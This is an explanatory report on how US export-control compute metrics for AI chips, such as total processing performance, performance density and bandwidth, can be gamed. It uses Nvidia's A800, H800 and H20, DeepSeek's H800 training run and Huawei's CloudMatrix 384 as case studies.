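# Gaming AI compute metrics through low-precision formats, sparsity and chip partitioning

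## What compute metrics count and how they can be gamed

Compute metrics are measurable properties of computing hardware, such as operations per second or the speed of the links between chips, that governments use to decide which hardware a rule restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, has applied them to AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to slow China's military use of AI. Researchers have proposed similar limits for treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cap on the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, set high enough for the chips to answer text queries but too low for them to join a large training run.

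Every compute rule has a metric, the quantity it measures, and a threshold, the value at which it starts to apply. Gaming a metric means gaining capability that the rule was meant to limit while keeping the measured value under the threshold. This is possible because capability depends on many hardware features and a metric covers only a few of them.

### The hardware

Training and running AI models consists largely of multiplying matrices. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations. In 2017, Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, began building circuits solely for this work, called Tensor Cores (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added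 a third in a single clock cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-accumulates, for a total of 64, or 128 operations. A chip with 640 such circuits running at 1.5 billion cycles per second performs about 123 trillion operations per second.

The speed also depends on the number format. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits makes the number less precise. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that 16-bit arithmetic runs faster than 32-bit arithmetic, takes less chip area and needs half the memory. Scientific simulation often requires 64 bits, but AI work tolerates far fewer, and Nvidia's chips since 2024 support 6-bit and 4-bit formats directly. One chip therefore has several speeds, and a figure in operations per second means little without the number of bits. Popular accounts of Nvidia's progress that compare older 16-bit speeds with newer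 4-bit ones report a growth rate nearly double what Del Sozzo and colleagues find.

A die is one piece of silicon. A package holds one or more dies, a board carries one or more packages, and a server is the computer that houses the boards. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon limits the size of a die, and the largest AI chips are close to that limit. Nvidia responded in 2024 by joining two dies in one package through a fast internal link. Smaller dies also tend to be cheaper because a larger share of them have no defects.

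Memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth both matter. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory, which in data-centre chips is usually high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. BIS's legal definition of interconnect bandwidth, in the Federal Register (2026), sums the data rates in both directions across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package.

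Limited memory bandwidth can keep a chip from reaching its advertised speed, a theoretical peak that assumes every arithmetic circuit works in every cycle. If a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and read 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, a program must perform 250 operations on each byte it reads to keep the circuits busy. A program that performs only 50 cannot exceed 200 trillion operations per second, a fifth of the peak, and extra arithmetic circuits would not speed it up. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

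### Total processing performance and performance density

The main US metric is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS (2023) defined it in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US export control list, the entry for advanced AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the number on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, so a circuit that multiplies a 16-bit number by a 4-bit number counts as 16-bit. The formula does not use the width of the running total C.

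Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different formats on one scale. In the notes' example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's formats yield different TPP values, the highest one counts, so a manufacturer cannot report a lower value by choosing another format. By contrast, adjusted peak performance, an older US metric for computers, covers only floating-point arithmetic at 64 bits or more, so a chip that does most of its work at 16 or 8 bits gets a low score however fast it is.

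Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it processes every value. The notes use this dense rate and disregard the higher rate that manufacturers quote when a chip skips zeros. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, at about 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is the same (989.5 × 16 = 15,832).

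Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. These are transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon, as they do in all leading manufacturing processes. A small die can have a modest TPP and still pack its arithmetic tightly, which would let a buyer assemble a powerful machine from many of them. Density is there to catch such chips. The thresholds of October 2023 combine the two metrics:

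| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any value |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rules were lighter for the two lower bands, in 3A090.b. Exporters of data-centre chips in those bands could apply for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. BIS also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts most graphics cards for video games.

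For data-centre chips, no density limit applies below a TPP of 1,600. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a chip falls outside every paragraph if its density is under 3.2, so a chip just short of 2,400 needs slightly more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. At 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6 and the area needed rises to more than 1,500 square millimetres, which no single die can supply. A company using one large die therefore has a strong reason to keep TPP just below 2,400.

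Where a threshold is set matters as much as its form. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening of US policy narrows the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

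### Five kinds of conduct

People use "gaming", "circumvention" and "loophole" for several different things, and the differences affect both the law and the remedy.

Fitting a product to a threshold means designing or trimming it so that its measured values fall just below the limit. The standard examples are the A800 and H800, which Nvidia derived from its leading chips to meet the 2022 thresholds. The measurement is accurate, and the product is weaker on the metric the rule uses.

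A designer can go further by cutting arithmetic performance and spending the silicon, power and money on memory or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP doesn't include. For some programs, the buyer loses little performance. The January 2026 rule closed part of this gap by limiting memory bandwidth alongside TPP. The Federal Register text also requires applicants to declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power, but BIS set no ceiling on any of them.

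A party can also do computation in a form that the metric's definition excludes. For example, it can use arithmetic that skips zeros, or run work in a data centre on chips sold for desktop computers. Definitions need exclusions to be workable, but each one lets some computation go uncounted.

Companies can stay under a compute limit by dividing the computing among more of whatever units the limit applies to, such as chips or data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. BIS faced the same problem in November 2026, when it began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold was an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000,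 equal to about 758 H100s, and it applied to "linked" data centres as well as single ones. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves those customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how quickly a new unit of measurement affects the way companies arrange their equipment.

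Manufacturers can misreport TPP by giving false values, because BIS takes the peak rate to be the highest figure they claim in their own literature. For the exports it opened to case-by-case review in 2026, BIS added a requirement that an independent US laboratory test samples from every shipment and confirm the declared specifications.

Only misreporting is plain cheating, because in the other four cases the declared numbers are true and the rule as written permits the result. A company can fairly argue that a numerical threshold exists so that sellers know in advance what they may sell, and that a chip with a TPP of 2,399 complies as fully as one with a TPP of 100. Industry also helped revise the parameters of 3A090. BIS wrote that it had worked extensively on them with its technical advisory committees, through which it consults industry.

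BIS has said that the threshold is meant to restrict China's ability to obtain chips that would advance its military modernisation. A chip that provides most of the restricted capability undermines that purpose whatever its TPP. This is a good reason to change the rule but a weaker one to condemn those who followed it, as the history of remote computing shows. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore use chips they could not import by renting access to them in third countries. In its November 2026 press release, BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop parties from circumventing the controls through such arrangements. Morrison Foerster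 calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

Whether a purchase counts as gaming the metric depends largely on what regulators meant to limit, and their intentions can be mixed. BIS chose to leave out graphics cards for video games with a TPP under 4,800. A player who buys one is using the exclusion as BIS intended, but a data centre that buys ten thousand of the same card is not, even though each card's TPP is the same.

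### Why states and companies face the same incentive

A company under an export rule wants to sell the most useful chip it can in a restricted market, and a state under a treaty wants the most capable computing it can have without an evident breach. Although the company is motivated by profit and the state by security, both choose a design x that maximizes capability C(x) while keeping the metric m(x) below a threshold T. If a design feature raises C and leaves m unchanged, both do well to add more of it until more is no longer worthwhile. The chips that companies have redesigned for the US rules are therefore useful evidence about how states might behave under a treaty.

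Gaming would mostly be harder to counter under a treaty than under US export controls. BIS can rewrite a threshold on its own, and did so within about a year of its first rule. Parties to a treaty usually need each other's consent to amend it, including the consent of any party that benefits from the loophole. A commercial chip maker has to publish specifications to win customers, but a state that builds chips for its own use can keep them secret, which would make a metric based on published specifications unusable. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert an agreement would come from well-resourced states, some of which may see a strategic benefit in violating it. Such a state could combine all five kinds of conduct, including misreporting.

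### US rules from 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and on the equipment for making them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS released the TPP and performance density thresholds set out above, which took effect on 17 November.
- 4 April 2024: BIS published corrections to the 2023 rules, which Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) reproduces in part.
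- 5 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory under a new paragraph, 3A090.c.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains, extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world.
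- 16 January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told chip factories to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless evidence such as a low transistor count shows otherwise.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.
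- 19 November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to large-scale remote computing and to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

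## AI chips redesigned to fit US export thresholds

Nvidia has twice redesigned its leading data-centre chips for sale in China to fit US export thresholds. It reduced the speed of chip-to-chip links in the A800 and H800 to meet the October 2022 rule, and the computing performance of the H20 to meet the October 2023 rule.

### The A800 and H800

BIS's October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a score of 4,800 or more, calculated much like TPP, and a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The transfer rate counted data moving in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

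The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data with other chips at 600 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips in a server. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 GB/s, kept the computing speed the same and sold the result as the A800.

The 2022 text made it risky to try to escape the controls just by cutting the A100's arithmetic performance by 4%. BIS defined an operation's bit length as that of its widest input or output, and the A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and produce 32-bit results. A strict reader could therefore score the chip at 312 × 32, or 9,984, although the rule's own example counted 16-bit arithmetic as 16 bits. BIS accepted in 2023 that the calculation was ambiguous.

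Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's arithmetic performance by 70% to bring its score from 15,832 to below 4,800. It slowed the link instead and sold the chip as the H800. When a rule covers only chips that meet two conditions, a designer can avoid it by failing just one, and can choose the one that matters less to customers.

Press reports have put the H800's link to other chips at about 300 GB/s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who run H800s at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, give a better figure of 400 GB/s in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. They also mention 200 GB/s, which is the rate in one direction, and they achieve about 160 GB/s of that in practice. The export rule counted every connection, so the H800's link to its host computer added about 128 GB/s, bringing the total to roughly 528 GB/s, still below the limit of 600.

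Zhao and colleagues say Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit speed for regulatory reasons. That cut did not affect the chip's status under 3A090, but it lowered the chip's adjusted peak performance, the older US metric for computers.

Both chips stayed on the export control list in a lower entry, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second. That entry required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea but not for ordinary sales to China. The October 2022 rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, but Nvidia said the A800 could not be.

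### How DeepSeek trained a model on H800s

How much the slower link limits a buyer depends on how well software can work around it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. The full run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek found V3 comparable on standard benchmarks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of 2024.

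V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This saves arithmetic, since V3 uses just 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, but the chips have to exchange a lot of data because DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Chips in the same server communicate over NVLink, while chips in different servers use InfiniBand, a networking standard, at 50 GB/s per chip. Without countermeasures, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

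The engineers reduced the traffic and hid most of what was left:

- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside. A token whose eight experts sat in eight servers would have needed eight copies, so the restriction halves the worst case.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halves the volume of that traffic.
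- They wrote DualPipe, a schedule under which chips compute on one batch of data while they exchange another.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single matrix multiplications across several chips, because it runs inefficiently over the H800's slower NVLink. To do without it they had to economise on memory.

These methods used some of the chip's processing capacity. Zhao and colleagues report that communication occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks during training.

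Only some of this was a response to the export rule. Nvidia had slowed only NVLink, the connection inside a server. DualPipe deals mainly with the network between servers, which ran at a speed also used in H100 clusters. The slower NVLink explains the decision not to use tensor parallelism, but it doesn't seem to have limited traffic between experts. DeepSeek-AI calculated that NVLink was still 3.2 times as fast as the network, so the cluster could have sent each token to as many as 13 experts in the same time, rather than the eight V3 uses. Neither paper includes a comparison run on H100s, so the size of the performance loss is unknown, but it was small enough for DeepSeek to train a competitive model.

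The number of chips may have mattered more than the links between them. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual number to just over 2,000.

Software also helps less when a model is answering users, because each new token has to pass through 61 layers in turn, with an exchange between chips at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 50 GB/s network limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if everything else is perfect. On a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, the same calculation gives about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical limits, but they suggest that a transfer-rate criterion restricts some uses of a chip much more than others, and that the 2022 threshold did little to restrict training.

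### Why BIS dropped the transfer rate

BIS had reached a similar view of training more than a year before DeepSeek published its report. In the October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that chips outside the original control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". When it announced the rule, BIS said it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter because of public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

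The rule's text is confusing about the transfer rate. BIS told one commenter that it was retaining this criterion, but the new thresholds omit it, and BIS confirmed the removal in its announcement.

Once the US dropped the transfer-rate criterion, a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under export controls. The A800 and H800 both exceeded it, so Nvidia could no longer sell them to China without a licence. Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they already had because the change applied to exports.

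The transfer rate threshold had been useful because a large training run needs many chips working together, and slow links make that harder. After BIS dropped the threshold, it relied on performance density to stop buyers from assembling a large machine from many small chips.

BIS also changed how the conditions combine, so designers can no longer avoid control by cutting back the less useful feature and keeping the other. Under the 2022 rule, a chip was exempt if it was below either limit. Since 2023, high TPP alone has been enough to bring a chip under control, and so has high density once TPP reaches 1,600.

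### The H20

Nvidia had to reduce performance further for its next China chip, the H20, to meet the new thresholds. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9.

With these values, the H20 falls outside every paragraph of 3A090. Its TPP is below the minimums of 4,800 in a.1 and 2,400 in b.1. It exceeds the 1,600 minimum in a.2 and b.2, but those paragraphs also require densities of at least 5.92 and 3.2, respectively. The H20's TPP is nearly 99% of the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 91% of the 3.2 threshold.

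At the H20's TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2) to keep its density under 3.2. An efficient new design with the same TPP would be far smaller, so its density would be higher and BIS would control it. A cut-down H100 is already large enough. BIS counts the whole area of a logic die, whether or not the circuits on it work, so disabling circuits lowers TPP, and therefore density, without reducing the area.

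Complying this way is expensive because Nvidia has to make a die as large as the H100's to sell a chip with 15% of its arithmetic throughput. But Nvidia could restore the full 900 GB/s link, since BIS no longer measured link speed, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at generating text than you would expect from its TPP.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink, GB/s | Position under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
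| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 transfer limit; controlled since 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Below the 2022 transfer limit; controlled since 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below all 2023 thresholds |

The H20 was a much weaker chip for training than the H800, which kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic. The 2023 thresholds therefore limited what Nvidia could sell, even though Nvidia designed chips to within a few per cent of them.

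Companies other than Nvidia also responded this way. CSET writes that chip designers, in the plural, developed products below the 2022 thresholds for the Chinese market.

Although the H20 stayed outside the published thresholds, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government thus returned to features that 3A090 left out, through a notice to one company and without amending the thresholds.

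Three months later the Trump administration reversed course. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, and that the change also cleared the way for AMD, a rival US chip designer.

### A ceiling above existing chips

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit existing export limits, but in January 2026 BIS set limits to fit existing chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the limits for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as two of the chips these limits were meant to fit. The chips still need a licence.

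The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 20,920, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is less than half a per cent below the limit of 21,000. BIS seems to have chosen that limit to admit the MI325X and little above it.

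The H200's TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, so any buyer with a licence had little reason left to choose the earlier, redesigned chip.

BIS also made it hard to design a new chip to fit the new ceiling. The policy covers only products that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, and applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. The total TPP a company ships to China and Macau in any product is also limited to half of what it has shipped to US customers in that product. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its export limit would be zero.

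Under the definitions, when a chip reaches memory over its interconnect, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, for which BIS set no ceiling. A company designing a new chip could therefore connect memory through the interconnect and stay under 6,500 GB/s. For now, the requirement that the product already be on sale prevents this.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

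Nvidia exported few H200s to China at first, even though the US government had approved sales (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

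By then China was restricting imports itself. The first H200s reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then rose before stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that in its third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper data-centre chips to China, and its forecast included no further licensed sales.

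### Compliance or evasion

The redesigned chips were legal when Nvidia introduced them. CSET writes that Nvidia and other designers "legally developed" them. BIS's 2023 announcement supports this, because it divided the rule changes into new parameters and measures against circumvention, and addressed the redesigned chips under parameters. The dispute is about whether a company that meets the letter of a threshold also has an obligation to respect its purpose.

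Nvidia's position in 2022 was that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control.

One commenter thought that companies' compliance programmes made further controls less necessary. BIS replied that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". BIS was arguing for better rules, but its reply came close to accepting that meeting the test was enough, and it fairly describes what Nvidia had done.

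Officials have nevertheless wanted to stop redesigns. In the same rule, BIS said performance density would help prevent "technical workarounds". Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned chip makers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold and it enabled China to do AI, she would control its export the very next day. The argument for this is that chips sold before a gap is closed keep working afterwards. BIS took a year to close the gap that the A800 and H800 had used, and DeepSeek's use of H800s is good evidence for the argument.

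The complaint is stronger for the H800 than for the H20. The H800 delivered nearly all of the training capability that BIS had meant to withhold, and Nvidia almost certainly knew this. BIS had a year's experience of redesigned chips and had consulted industry on the parameters when it chose the later thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. To meet them, Nvidia gave the H20 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. An official who thinks the H20 is too capable is objecting to where BIS set the thresholds and to its decision to leave memory out of them.

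The government's own decisions also make it hard to hold companies to the purpose of the controls as well as the text, because a company trying to follow that purpose would have had to reinterpret it after each decision. In 2025 the government stopped H20 exports and allowed them again within four months, without changing the thresholds. In January 2026 it opened the way for exports of a much stronger chip, saying this would help secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

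This uncertainty discourages redesign, because a chip that meets today's limits may become unsaleable before its maker recovers the costs. When the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In November 2026, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle.

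## Trading arithmetic for memory and interconnect

Under a TPP limit, adding memory bandwidth and faster links recovers more capability for some workloads than for others.

A language model answers a user in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip reads each parameter from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip must read the parameters again for each token, so memory bandwidth matters more. Training resembles prefill because the model processes many tokens together.

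### The roofline model

Engineers estimate which resource will limit a program with the roofline model:

achieved speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The two limits meet at the chip's ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculates a ridge point of about 74 operations per byte for the H20 (296 trillion 8-bit operations per second ÷ 4.0 TB/s) and about 590 for the H100 (1,979 ÷ 3.35).

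When a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters generates text for a single user, the chip reads 70 GB and performs two operations per parameter for every token. The H20 can read the model 57 times a second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the H100 48 times, so the H20 is 19% faster. The H20 uses less than 3% of its peak arithmetic throughput, and the H100 uses about a third of 1%.

Serving several users in a batch raises the number of operations per byte, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user. The table gives the limits in trillions of operations per second.

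| Operations per byte | Example | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One user, the 70-billion-parameter model above | 8 | 6.7 |
| 11 | 64 users, a large DeepSeek model | 44 | 37 |
| 88 | Point at which the two chips draw level | 296 | 296 |
| 1,000 | Prompt processing or training | 296 | 1,979 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the chips perform equally at about 44 users. Liu's figure of 11 for the DeepSeek model is low for a batch of 64 because each token uses only a few of the model's experts, while the batch as a whole needs most of them. The chip also has to read a separate key-value cache, the stored record of the conversation so far, for each user.

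In prefill, by contrast, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Liu calculates that 16 H20s working at half their peak would need 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 8,000 tokens with the DeepSeek model, and 16 H100s would need 38.

### Measured performance of the H20

The roofline gives upper limits, and in practice the H20 does less well than it suggests. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Both groups ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two kinds of task:

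- On maths problems that needed long reasoning and few turns, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time, depending on batch size.
- On a game with 20 to 100 turns, in which the model repeatedly reads new input, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

The six H20s outperformed the two H800s in the first comparison despite a lower combined TPP (14,208 against 31,664), but they had three times as many chips. If the work divided evenly, each H20 did only 42% to 68% as much as an H800, even with its faster memory. The H20's advantage was its price, since an H800 cost 2.85 times as much. On the game, each H800 was up to 5.7 times as fast as an H20, fairly close to the 6.7 times that their TPPs would predict.

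Large services lose more of the H20's advantage because they use bigger batches. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a server of eight chips processed 16,500 input tokens per second or generated 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 50,302 and 17,373 per eight H100s running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, at about the same prompt length. The H100s were about three times as fast at both tasks. The comparison is imperfect because LMSYS spread generation over 72 chips and Ant Group over 16, and LMSYS partly simulated its generation result. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that an H20 equals an H100 at generating text for large numbers of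 users.

Zhang and colleagues found that the H20's spare arithmetic capacity runs out as the chip handles more requests at once. They used speculative decoding, in which a small predictor guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. This takes extra arithmetic but avoids reading the parameters separately for each token. Making more guesses raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, but cut it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests, because wrong guesses used arithmetic capacity that other requests needed.

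When serving a single user, the H20 can get close to the speed of a far stronger chip. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for one user of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on eight H20s. The best reported speed on Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic in the formats each system used, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

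These H20s each carried 141 GB of memory, up from 96 GB in the original version. Nvidia could make that upgrade without raising the chip's TPP. Much of the speed also came from software. In a two-server setup, speculative decoding raised one user's rate from about 38 tokens per second to between 150 and 174 for most prompt lengths.

Even when serving a single user, a chip rarely reaches the bandwidth on its datasheet. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user reached 19% to 31% of the speed that its memory bandwidth would allow. Nvidia's L4, a smaller chip with much slower memory, reached 35% to 81%. In *RPU* (2026), H100s running a larger model with 32 requests used 32% of their peak bandwidth. The chips spend part of the time starting each small piece of work and waiting for data to arrive. Extra bandwidth doesn't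 shorten those delays, so a designer who trades arithmetic for memory gains less than the roofline implies.

### Linking many weaker chips

A designer can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them with fast links. Huawei did this with CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its Ascend 910C processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that switches connect every processor to every other, and that bandwidth between servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside a server. The 48 servers therefore behave much like a single large machine.

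Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares it with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 linked chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, quadrillions | 300 | 180 |
| Memory, TB | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, GB/s in each direction | 350 | 900 |
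| Power, kW | 559 | 145 |

Each Huawei chip has a slower link than its Nvidia counterpart, but the link connects over five times as many chips. A cap on link speed per chip would not limit how many chips can be linked.

The design requires a lot of power and networking hardware. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. The layout that Zuo and colleagues describe implies that a system contains 448 switch chips, more than its 384 processors, and that four of its 16 racks hold only switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that it also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. They add that Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They argue that China can accept the higher energy use because it has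 plenty of electricity and is short of advanced chips.

Huawei's own tests suggest that the system works well. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 processors and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips. Each Ascend processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second, compared with 6,288 for an H100, and generated 1,943 output tokens per second, compared with 2,172. Both rates are about 90% of the H100's, although the Ascend has only about three-quarters of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic throughput.

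The fast links probably contributed. Overlapping communication with computation improved decode by 6% to 9% on CloudMatrix, while LMSYS had reported 35% on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mainly to Huawei's network, which left less communication delay to hide.

The exchanges between chips at every layer limit how fast a linked system can answer one user, as they do on DeepSeek's H800s. Liu calculates that 16 H20s could read the parameters needed for one token of the large DeepSeek model in 0.6 milliseconds. The 122 exchanges between chips would take at least another 4 milliseconds, limiting a single user to about 205 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Most of that delay comes from the software that starts each exchange, so faster cables would not help much.

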